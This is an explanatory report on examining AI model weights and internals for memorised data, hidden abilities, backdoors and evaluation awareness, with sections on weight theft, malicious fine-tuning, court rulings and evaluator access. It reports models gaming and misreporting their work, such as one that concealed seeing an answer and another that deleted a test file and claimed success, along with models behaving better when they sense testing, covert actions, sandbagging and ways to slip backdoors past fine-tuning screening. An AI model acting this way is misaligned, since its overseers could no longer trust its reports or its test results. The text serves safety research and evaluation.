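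A low rate is harder to interpret. GPT-4.1's 4.0% for Harry Potter reflects its refusal to continue, and it is unknown how much of the book its weights hold. A developer can also train a model to resist a particular measurement. Reisizadeh and colleagues designed an unlearning method that makes forgotten text harder to recover with their layer-by-layer readers. On a set of news articles, it cut the model's score for word-for-word recall from 56.3 to 0.9. After 75 steps of retraining on a small part of the forgotten material, the score rose to 26.8.

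Some of that recovery may be new learning. Two other unlearned models reached 73.2 and 78.9 after the same retraining, well above the original model's 56.3, so they must have learned some of the text during retraining. The experiment can't show how much of the 26.8 came from text that had stayed in the weights after unlearning.

Every extraction rate depends on the attacks that somebody has tried, with or without the weights. A guarantee that covers untried attacks has to come from the training procedure. The best-known is differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the result, usually by adding noise during training. A procedure has this property at level ε if including a record never changes the probability of any set of weights by more than a factor of eᵋ. Sablayrolles and colleagues proved that an attacker's confidence that a record was in the training data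 is then at most

λ + ε ÷ 4

even if the attacker has all the weights. If half the candidates were in the training set and ε is 0.01, the attacker can never be more than 50.25% sure about any of them. At an ε of 2 the limit reaches 100%, so it no longer rules anything out. Stronger privacy generally makes the model less accurate, and a developer can't add the guarantee to a model it has already trained without it.

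## What developers have seen inside their frontier models

When researchers plant a secret in a model, they can check whether a detection method finds it. Developers can't do this with their newest models, because nobody knows in advance what there is to find. They can only check whether an internal reading fits other evidence. Anthropic has published the most detailed results of this kind, mainly in its system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models.

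Much of this work concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test might behave worse in ordinary use. Testers can easily spot this awareness when the model mentions it in its answer or written reasoning. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of the current Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also used white-box tools to look for signs of awareness that the model's text never mentioned.

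### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic's main tool for this was the natural language autoencoder, described by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes the activation h at one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, producing ĥ. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the average of

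‖h − ĥ‖²

A description counts as good if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation, so training doesn't require anyone to supply correct descriptions. Activation oracles, by contrast, learn from questions with known answers.

This goal doesn't require readable text, and the two parts could settle on a private code. To discourage that, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries of ordinary text written by another Claude model. They then measured the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructor recovered:

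1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so their ordinary meaning seems to carry the information.

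A description can lead to a good reconstruction and still contain false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Such errors were common, and training did not make them rarer. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Researchers can check claims about the passage against its text, but they can't check claims about what the model was "thinking" in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser, itself a full language model, could infer things that the activation does not contain.

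The tool has produced at least one lead that people could confirm without it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, as if the user were a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

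Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test on a version of the company's 2025 auditing game, using a small Claude model trained to exploit reward models. An AI investigator with the autoencoder found the model's hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder therefore helped, although most attempts still failed. Autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed individual odd habits but not the motivation behind them. Investigators that could search the documents from the model's first stage of training did well with search alone, and adding the autoencoder didn't improve their results.

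### Counting unspoken recognition

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with automated audits, in which another AI puts the model through invented scenarios. The researchers removed scenarios that openly mentioned tests or monitoring. They then ran the verbaliser just before each of the model's replies, and a grader judged whether the verbaliser's description referred to a test.

Anthropic found no sign of evaluation awareness in 83.0% of turns (single replies by the model), ambiguous signs in 9.4% and awareness in 7.6%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives the breakdown as 6.5% unspoken and 0.8% spoken, so awareness that only the white-box tools detected was about eight times as common as awareness stated in the text. Some unspoken awareness appeared in 28.7% of whole conversations, a larger share because one such turn is enough for a conversation to count.

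In one scenario, a credit union customer asked to add a beneficiary to their accounts and subtly hinted at planning suicide. Mythos Preview gently offered crisis-line details and, in its written reasoning, treated the customer as someone who might be in distress. But the verbaliser's output described the exchange as an "AI safety test scenario".

As a control, Anthropic applied the same method to 465 transcripts of its own staff using Claude for coding. Only 7 of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%) showed unspoken awareness. But coding is much less dramatic than a conversation about suicide or enriched uranium, and Anthropic notes that false signs might be more common in high-stakes conversations with real users. Anthropic also built another white-box tool, a simple probe for evaluation awareness, but it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so the 6.5% is a rough figure.

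The often-quoted figure of 16% comes from a different model and a different counting method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 sets of test questions and tasks. They took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of those tokens' descriptions referred to a test. Awareness appeared in 16% of transcripts from a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. The model did not mention a test in any of them. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and under 1% for ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share.

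Because one description in 50 is enough, the result depends heavily on the number of tokens. If tokens were independent and each had a probability p of being flagged, the share of transcripts counted as aware would be

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

With 50 tokens read per transcript, a p of only 0.35% gives 16%, and reading 100 tokens would give 29%. This calculation treats tokens from the same transcript as independent, which isn't really true. Still, the 16% clearly doesn't mean that the model thought there was a 16% chance it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the counting rule arbitrary and recommend using it only to compare tests or conditions. The rule can also undercount. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, Opus 4.6 mentioned its suspicions more often than the tool detected them, apparently because the randomly chosen tokens missed the relevant passage.

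The comparisons between conditions are more convincing than the percentages. Readings stayed low even on real conversations flagged for harmful content, which resemble safety tests more than ordinary coding does. Readings also fell or stayed level on all eleven sets of tests when another Claude model rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance. In one rewrite, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab.

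Black-box testers can rewrite prompts too, but would find it harder to check whether the rewriting worked. They could ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work, but point out that the model could be dishonest or could reach its conclusion only when asked.

### Suppressing the recognition

To test whether these signs affect what the model does, Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview during the audits. The researchers computed a direction from pairs of similar prompts, one in which an AI agent recognises a test and one in which it doesn't, and pushed the model's activations away from that direction at every layer. They did the same with two related directions, one for outputs being monitored and one for behaving differently when observed. For comparison, they used directions from pairs unrelated to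 safety, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. The push was about a tenth of the size of a typical activation, because stronger pushes made the output degenerate.

Suppressing the signs of recognition made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. Its help with users' harmful requests increased most. Unprompted deception and compliance with harmful instructions from the system's operator rose less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The irrelevant directions had effects that were weaker or indistinguishable from chance. Even with its recognition suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

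This is stronger evidence than a probe reading because it involves an intervention and a control. A probe may detect words that are common in tests, even if they don't affect the model's behaviour. If removing a direction changes behaviour and removing unrelated directions does not, the behaviour must depend on something along that direction. The ordinary audits had therefore somewhat underestimated how often the model would misbehave if it didn't recognise a test.

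The direction may still represent more than test recognition, such as a general wariness that makes the model refuse more requests. Another experiment in the same system card shows that a feature's label can mislead. Anthropic steered a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" in a case where the model had searched for login credentials. Suppressing the feature made the model continue the task by ordinary means. Moderately amplifying it also reduced the search for credentials, because the model refused more often. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased misconduct, while stronger amplification made the model refuse instead.

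When a model writes that it suspects it is being tested, testers can edit that reasoning without touching the model's activations. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research did this with OpenAI's o3 model. Removing thoughts about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and in a separate comparison, inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. This method requires permission to edit the reasoning, which ordinary black-box access doesn't include, but it doesn't require the weights. It can't work when a model recognizes a test without writing that down, and Apollo Research cites this problem in asking for deeper access.

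### Probes and answers in eleven open models

Outside researchers can study evaluation awareness in models with public weights. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) compares probes with the models' own answers on 11 models with up to 32 billion weights. Manek used 400 prompts, half from tests and half from real use. He computed a probe direction at every layer from 203 separate pairs of examples, and measured how well each direction separated the two kinds of prompt. Each model also had to label every prompt with one word, "evaluation" or "deployment".

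The probe's AUC was higher than the accuracy of the model's answers in ten of the eleven models. The gap was widest in Llama 3.2 1B, where the AUC was 0.873 and the accuracy 0.508. Chance is 0.5 on both scales, but AUC measures only how well the probe's scores rank the prompts, without a cut-off, while accuracy requires a definite answer to each prompt.

A rough conversion is possible if the probe's scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width. The best achievable accuracy is then

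Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) ÷ √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table applies this to six of the models.

| Model | Probe, AUC | Same probe, as approximate accuracy | Model's answers, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 79% | 50.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 72% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 69% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 69% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 61% | 61.0% |
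| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 56% | 50.7% |

After the conversion, the probe still does much better than asking the model for Llama 3.2 1B, but no better for Gemma 2 9B and worse for Gemma 2 2B. The comparison also favours the probes because Manek reports the best layer for each model, chosen on the same prompts that produced the score, but used only one wording of the question. Llama 3.2 1B gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts, so it may have struggled more with the instructions than with recognising tests.

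A probe can also succeed without the model recognising anything. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the probe performed best at the first of the model's 48 layers (relative depth 0.021). Manek took readings before each layer's attention step, and at that point in the first layer, the activations reflect only which tokens are in the prompt. The probe was therefore sorting prompts by their vocabulary, before the model had combined the words. Manek treats the probe scores as evidence that the information is recoverable, not that the model uses it.

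### Explaining misconduct that testers had already seen

Anthropic also used white-box tools to study why its models had broken rules. The misconduct was already visible in the transcripts, and the internal evidence mainly helped in assessing intent.

An early version of Mythos Preview had to estimate a number without reading the database records that contained the answer. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and submitted it without disclosing that it had seen it. It also widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion, reasoning in writing that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anyone who read the reasoning could have caught this. The activations also showed that features associated with cheating became active only after the answer appeared, which suggests that the overly broad search was an honest mistake.

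In another case, Mythos Preview was told to fix five failing tests without modifying the test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model's written reasoning never mentioned grading, but the verbaliser's descriptions referred to it at about 10% of tokens. The instructions had said that most of the reward came from making the failing tests pass, so the activations would be expected to reflect this. Anthropic's sparse autoencoders showed no feature for graders, perhaps because they were too small to have learned one. Anthropic did not test whether the activations related to grading influenced the deletion.

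In a later system card, from June 2026, Anthropic reports similar findings for Claude Mythos 5. The model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and Anthropic concluded from the model's internals that it was aware of transgressing. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog's summary of the card, reports that the model had hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where it had a high risk of gaming the grader. According to the summary, this awareness affected how the model presented its work but not the code itself.

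White-box tools aren't always the best way to explain a model's behavior. When Anthropic tried to find out why further training had made Mythos Preview more prone to some kinds of misconduct, it could not tie the change to particular internal features. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases was enough to find the examples responsible.

### No hidden ability has come to light this way

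No developer appears to have published a case where inspecting a frontier model's internals revealed an ability that testing had missed. The published findings are about what a model recognised or was inclined to do.

The nearest case involves Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave it 129 questions with two possible answers each. It answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the prompt suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer. Suppressing a single feature linked to refusal restored accuracy to 93%. The experiment explains how the model withheld correct answers, but it did not reveal any knowledge that testers would have missed, because the model had already answered every question correctly without the suggestion of harm.

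Open models provide better evidence of hidden abilities. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined the individual units of models after unlearning meant to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, as retraining experiments had already found for biology. Because the knowledge had been deliberately suppressed, these results don't show that ordinary testing of a frontier model would miss an ability.

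### From research tool to production monitor

Developers have started to value white-box tools more for practical uses like these than for the prospect of fully explaining a model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced such a change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had partly influenced his thinking.

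A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, testers who can read only the text will miss more.

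Tools that translate activations into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The computing they require has been another obstacle. The verbaliser that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described in May 2026 generated about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would have required 5 million tokens. Probes and sparse autoencoders take far less computing and may be easier to run at scale, but they can detect only concepts that someone trained them to detect or that they happened to learn.

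## How safeguards around a model change what a finding in the weights is worth

Suppose a model appears to have almost no knowledge of hazardous biology, but inspectors find that brief retraining restores most of it, as it did in many of Che and colleagues' unlearned models. How much this finding matters depends on who can retrain the model or recover the knowledge some other way, which in turn depends on how the developer makes the model available.

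### The same finding in five situations

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can surround it with filters, rate limits, account checks and monitoring. These system-level safeguards are separate from the weights, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without them.

| Situation | Who can bring out a withheld ability | Who can set off a backdoor | Who can extract stored data | What stands in the way |
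|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered online service | A user with a successful jailbreak | Any user who knows the trigger | A user whose prompts get past the filters | Refusals and all system-level safeguards |
| Fine-tuning service | A customer whose examples pass screening | The same users, and customers can plant new backdoors | A customer who retrains the model to recite text | The same safeguards, plus screening and safety training |
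| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone who can get the trigger into someone's copy | Anyone, by any method | Whatever training put into the weights, plus any filters a host adds |
| Stolen weights | The thief | The thief, if they know the trigger | The thief | Security before the theft, and little afterwards |
| Use inside the developer | Staff who may retrain the model | Anyone whose text reaches the model | Staff with access | Access controls, logs and human review |

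Users of a filtered online service can't retrain the model, so they would need a prompt that recovers the suppressed capability. In Che and colleagues' main tests, no prompt raised the best-suppressed model's score far above chance. In this setting, a finding in the weights is mainly a warning that such a prompt may exist. The developer can prepare by filtering answers for hazardous biology, whatever prompt produced them.

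A fine-tuning service lets customers retrain the model. The provider can reject training files about dangerous biology, but Hossain and colleagues describe ways around this screening, such as hiding the harmful behaviour behind a backdoor or mixing a few harmful examples into harmless ones. A customer might also restore the ability by accident, since training on Wikipedia was enough to undo some of the safeguards O'Brien and colleagues tested. The retrained model stays on the provider's servers, though, so the provider can still filter its answers and close the customer's account.

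With open weights, anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the inspectors' experiment and keep the result. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Its model card, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), acknowledges that OpenAI can't add protections or revoke access after release. Companies that host the model can install filters, but someone who wants the dangerous answers will run their own copy without them.

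A backdoor in open weights is a different problem, because its likely victims are the people running the model, and they want protection. Finding the trigger lets a host delete it from incoming prompts, a safeguard that almost completely disabled Khilar's backdoors.

The developer's own staff may already know what the biology finding shows. Developers often make "helpful-only" versions of their models, trained not to refuse, as OpenAI has done for gpt-oss-120b and ChatGPT agent. Staff with access to such a version don't need to restore abilities that refusals suppress. Hidden behaviours are a bigger concern when the developer uses the model internally, particularly to write the company's code. A backdoor could respond to a phrase in a document the model reads as part of its work, and filters designed for customers' requests may not cover that.

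### How hard weights are to steal

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can retrain it as freely as an open model. Something similar happened in early 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model and someone posted them online within about a week.

The most detailed public study of weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and co-authors at the research organisation RAND. The 2024 study lists 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs to the best-resourced state operations. It concludes that protection against the most capable states would require much more investment over several years. A developer that relies on filters to contain a dangerous ability therefore also relies on its defences against theft.

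The size of the weights helps the defender. Copying a file takes

time = size of the file ÷ speed of the connection

The file for gpt-oss-120b is 60.8 gibibytes, or about 522 gigabits. At 100 megabits a second, a thief could copy it in under an hour and a half. If outgoing data were limited to 1 megabit a second, copying it would take six days, and copying the 2 terabytes of a model with a trillion weights would take about six months. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data in May 2025. A thief could shorten the transfer by first storing each weight less precisely. Converting a file from 16 bits per weight to the 4.25 bits used for most of gpt-oss-120b's weights would shrink it to roughly a quarter of its size.

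Part of a model can also leak through its ordinary interface, even if the file holding the weights is secure. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and co-authors used queries to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, though one layer isn't enough to run or retrain a model.

### Whether to test the model or the system

Some people argue that testers should concentrate on the deployed system, because that is what users and attackers deal with, and that blocking a useful product over a flaw nobody can reach does more harm than good. A developer that offers a model only through a chat window could reasonably object to being judged on what retraining brings out.

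Testing the system can also reveal dangers that the weights don't contain, for instance when a company connects a harmless model to a search tool or to software that lets it do damage.

One reason to test the model itself is that filters make mistakes and attackers can keep trying. If a filter misses 1% of harmful requests and attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 10% chance of getting a request through in ten attempts and an even chance in 69. Rate limits and account bans help by keeping the number of attempts small. If the model also refuses 99% of the requests that pass the filter, the attacker needs about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of getting past both safeguards. This assumes that the two fail independently, but a request written in a cipher might get past both.

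Filters are a particularly poor defence against backdoors because they screen for content that somebody has recognised as harmful. An ordinary filter would flag neither the project name that triggered Bulut's backdoor nor the altered web address in the resulting code. Limiting the number of requests doesn't help either, because an attacker who knows the trigger needs only one attempt.

System tests also become a poor guide to risk when the developer changes the system, for example by loosening a filter, starting to offer fine-tuning or publishing the weights. A test of which capabilities retraining can bring out remains useful as long as the weights stay the same, although better attacks may later bring out more.

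How much safeguards count should depend on the flaw and on how hard the release is to reverse. If a model in an online service has a withheld ability, good filters should count for a lot, and the developer can tighten them if someone finds a jailbreak. They should count for much less if the flaw is a backdoor. Before an open release, testers need to retrain the model themselves, because other people will retrain it once they have the weights.

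### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, through what it calls malicious fine-tuning. Earlier developers had mostly estimated the dangers of open models by measuring how often they refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this measures only the released version, which an attacker can modify.

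They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The attack had two parts:

1. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. This brought refusals close to 0% without lowering its score on difficult science questions.
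2. Further training aimed to improve its skills. For biology, the model practised web research, studied expert material and looked for errors that another model, OpenAI's o3, had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 hacking challenges.

The biology results depended heavily on the kind of task:

| Biology test | Human experts | gpt-oss-120b after malicious fine-tuning |
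|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for experts' consensus | Between the two |
| Correcting errors in published protocols | Median 42%, consensus 54% | Below both |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | Below the experts |

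OpenAI rates a model's biological capability "High" if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model didn't reach that level, mainly because it was weak at correcting protocols. The retrained model also did worse on most of OpenAI's tests than o3, which was below the threshold too. The two models averaged about the same on four more biology tests run by SecureBio, an outside organisation.

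Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. The experiment therefore measures what an attacker could do with the weights and internet access more than what the weights contain. That is the right thing to measure when deciding whether to release a model, but the result is weak evidence about hidden knowledge.

Retraining achieved little in cybersecurity. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. After retraining, the model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws might accept that many attempts, but hundreds of failures against a live system would probably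 attract attention. In five exercises that simulated attacks on a whole network, every model scored zero without help.

#### What the test could not rule out

OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what attackers already had. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model did about as well as gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain those other models, so they probably underestimated their capabilities, which strengthens the conclusion that the release added little. But successive developers could each correctly say that their model was only slightly more dangerous than the last, and Wallace and colleagues warn that these small increases could eventually take open models past the threshold.

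The test also gives no firm upper limit on the model's abilities. The training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and nobody added back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. OpenAI had also halved some biological data, but after similar anti-refusal training, gpt-oss-120b did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model without that reduction. This is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that their filtered models resisted retraining, because halving some data is much milder than removing every document a strict filter catches.

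An attacker can return to published weights years later with better training methods and tools. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the best open models are only several months behind the best closed ones, so a danger that developers now contain with filters may soon exist in an open model without those filters.

### When safeguards mislead testers

Safeguards can also make a model look less capable than it is. Before retraining, gpt-oss-120b scored 0 on the long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The retrained model beat the experts, so the earlier score greatly understated what the model knew.

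An outright refusal is easy to spot, and testers can count it separately from a wrong answer, as OpenAI did after outside reviewers recommended it. A deliberately vague answer is harder to classify. A tester using an online service also may not know whether the model refused or a filter stopped the answer. That distinction matters if the weights are stolen, because the thief would have the model without the filter but would still need to remove a trained refusal.

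Evaluators therefore ask for versions with fewer safeguards. Switching off a filter leaves the weights unchanged, but removing refusals to make a "helpful-only" model usually requires more training, which changes them. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 to estimate what attackers might get from the released model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into harmless pieces. For cybersecurity, they used the ordinary version because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

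Testers don't need the weights to test a model without its refusals. A developer can make a helpful-only version and offer it through an interface, which Charnock and colleagues still count as black-box access. The testers then have to trust that the developer removed the refusals thoroughly. They could also miss sandbagging, because the sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' game kept underperforming after being trained not to refuse.

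Comparing a model's scores with and without safeguards shows how much the product's safety depends on those safeguards. If the model does poorly in both tests, a failed filter matters less. If it does well only without safeguards, the developer needs strong evidence that the safeguards will hold and that nobody can steal the weights.

### What the law makes of data in the weights

Data stored in a model's weights may have legal consequences even if nobody extracts it. EU data protection law applies to a model that contains personal data but not to an anonymous one. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, set out how to tell the difference in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024.

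The Board rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Regulators must judge each case, and a model qualifies only if two things are both very unlikely:

- Someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model.
- Someone could obtain such data through queries, whether or not they meant to.

These conditions roughly match white-box and black-box testing, so a clean result from queries alone isn't enough. Regulators have to consider all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board notes that regulators might reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only a company's employees can use. The same weights could count as anonymous in one situation and as personal data in another.

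#### Song lyrics in Munich

Under copyright law, it matters whether the weights contain a copy of a work. GEMA, which represents composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of well-known German songs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. The court treated both the memorised lyrics in the model and the lyrics in its answers as reproductions (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). An exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training data but not the memorisation.

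The evidence in the case came from the model's outputs. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's summary, *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, simple requests for a song's words were enough to produce the lyrics, which were too long and complex for coincidence. OpenAI argued that its models learn general patterns and that GEMA had to identify specific data inside them. The court disagreed and said, in a passage translated by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), that "it can remain open how memorization works in detail".

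This reasoning is sound for text that the model reproduces, but it doesn't help an author whose work the model has memorised and won't recite. That author might need output probabilities or access to the weights to prove that the model memorised it.

#### Photographs in London

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in a case about Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. The photo agency Getty Images had accused the model's developer, Stability AI, of using millions of Getty's pictures. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had unlawfully brought into the country. According to the law firm Sidley (2025), the court rejected this because the weights didn't store or contain any of Getty's images.

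The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Passages quoted by the lawyer Sookman (2025) show that the London dispute had narrowed to whether a model could be an infringing copy if it "never contains or stores those copies", while the Munich case concerned models that had reproduced the lyrics. A British court might decide differently about a model that reproduced a photograph almost exactly. Neither judgment establishes how often models memorise their training data.

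Both cases went to appeal. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the German case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. It was still under appeal on 31 July 2026, when the regional court that first decided it ruled largely for GEMA against the AI music company Suno, in a judgment that was also not yet final (*KI-Urteil*, 2026). In Britain, Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, and the judge said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) describes Getty taking its case to the Court of Appeal.

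#### Where the weights are, and what the system adds

Where the weights are stored could matter as much as what they contain. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that Stability brought weights into the UK only for the downloadable version of its model. The web version ran on servers abroad, so it would probably remain lawful even if Getty won. The order against OpenAI similarly forbids storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells.

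Other courts may not need to examine the weights. According to Taylor Wessing, the judge in the US case *Kadrey v. Meta* considered memorisation only as a risk that the model would repeat protected text and so harm the market for the books. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, the first case about generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice, a Hungarian publisher accused Google of using its news articles to train and run the Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Szpunar (2026) advised the court in November 2026 not to answer the questions about training, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on those articles.

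The Advocate General found a possible infringement in the way Gemini looks up articles on the web and reuses them in its answers, according to *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on his opinion. Text that a chatbot retrieves this way needn't be in its weights, so only a test of the whole system would reveal the problem.

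## What access outside inspectors get

An outside inspector of a closed model can use only the methods its developer allows. Most of the experiments with retraining, probes and edited activations used open models or were run by a developer's own staff. To run such experiments on a closed model, an outsider has to negotiate with the developer over how deeply they can examine the model, how much they can learn about how it was built, and how long they can work on it.

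### Access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues treat depth of access, information and time separately, because having a lot of one can be of little use without the others. They combine the first two into three access levels and suggest when each might be suitable.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
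| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The information covers training data, the setup the model runs in, the developer's internal tests, and its safeguards. For training data, minimal disclosure includes the topics and websites that the developer left out. Substantial disclosure includes the share of the data that could serve both harmless and dangerous purposes, and an estimate of how much of it got past the filters. Comprehensive disclosure lets evaluators run controlled searches of the data.

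Information about a model's training can be as useful as a look at its activations. In one version of Anthropic's auditing game, investigators did well just by searching the training documents. A low score on a biology test also means more if the inspector knows that the developer removed hazardous documents before training. Sometimes inspectors get only an assurance from the developer. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI attested to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

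Outside evaluators often have little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. Short deadlines are a particular problem for retraining experiments, as the testers in the sandbagging game found when they ran out of time. But during a long evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the evaluators tested.

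Charnock and colleagues expect white-box access to give the most accurate assessments. In their scheme, grey-box access includes fine-tuning and reading some activations, and white-box access adds the power to change activations. For finding withheld abilities, moving from black-box to grey-box access probably helps more than moving from grey-box to white-box, because fine-tuning produced most of the large recoveries in published experiments.

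### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can sign to help show they comply with the AI Act. According to Apollo Research, adequate access for in-house evaluators under Appendix 3.4 of the Code includes the model's written reasoning and, "as appropriate", activations, gradients and logits (the scores a model gives possible next tokens).

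The Code is less definite about access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report that it requires "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but does not specify what any of these involves. They believe the three phrases correspond to their own three levels. On that reading, a developer that offered only black-box access and minimal information could argue that it had followed best practice.

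*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a news digest by MINT Research, reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded in January 2026 to promote independent audits, reads the Code as requiring adequate access, information and time for qualified outside evaluators. But adequate access need not include activations. Apollo Research wants governments to issue guidelines on what counts as "state of the art" access under Appendix 3.5, which suggests that outsiders lack a clear right to see a model's internals.

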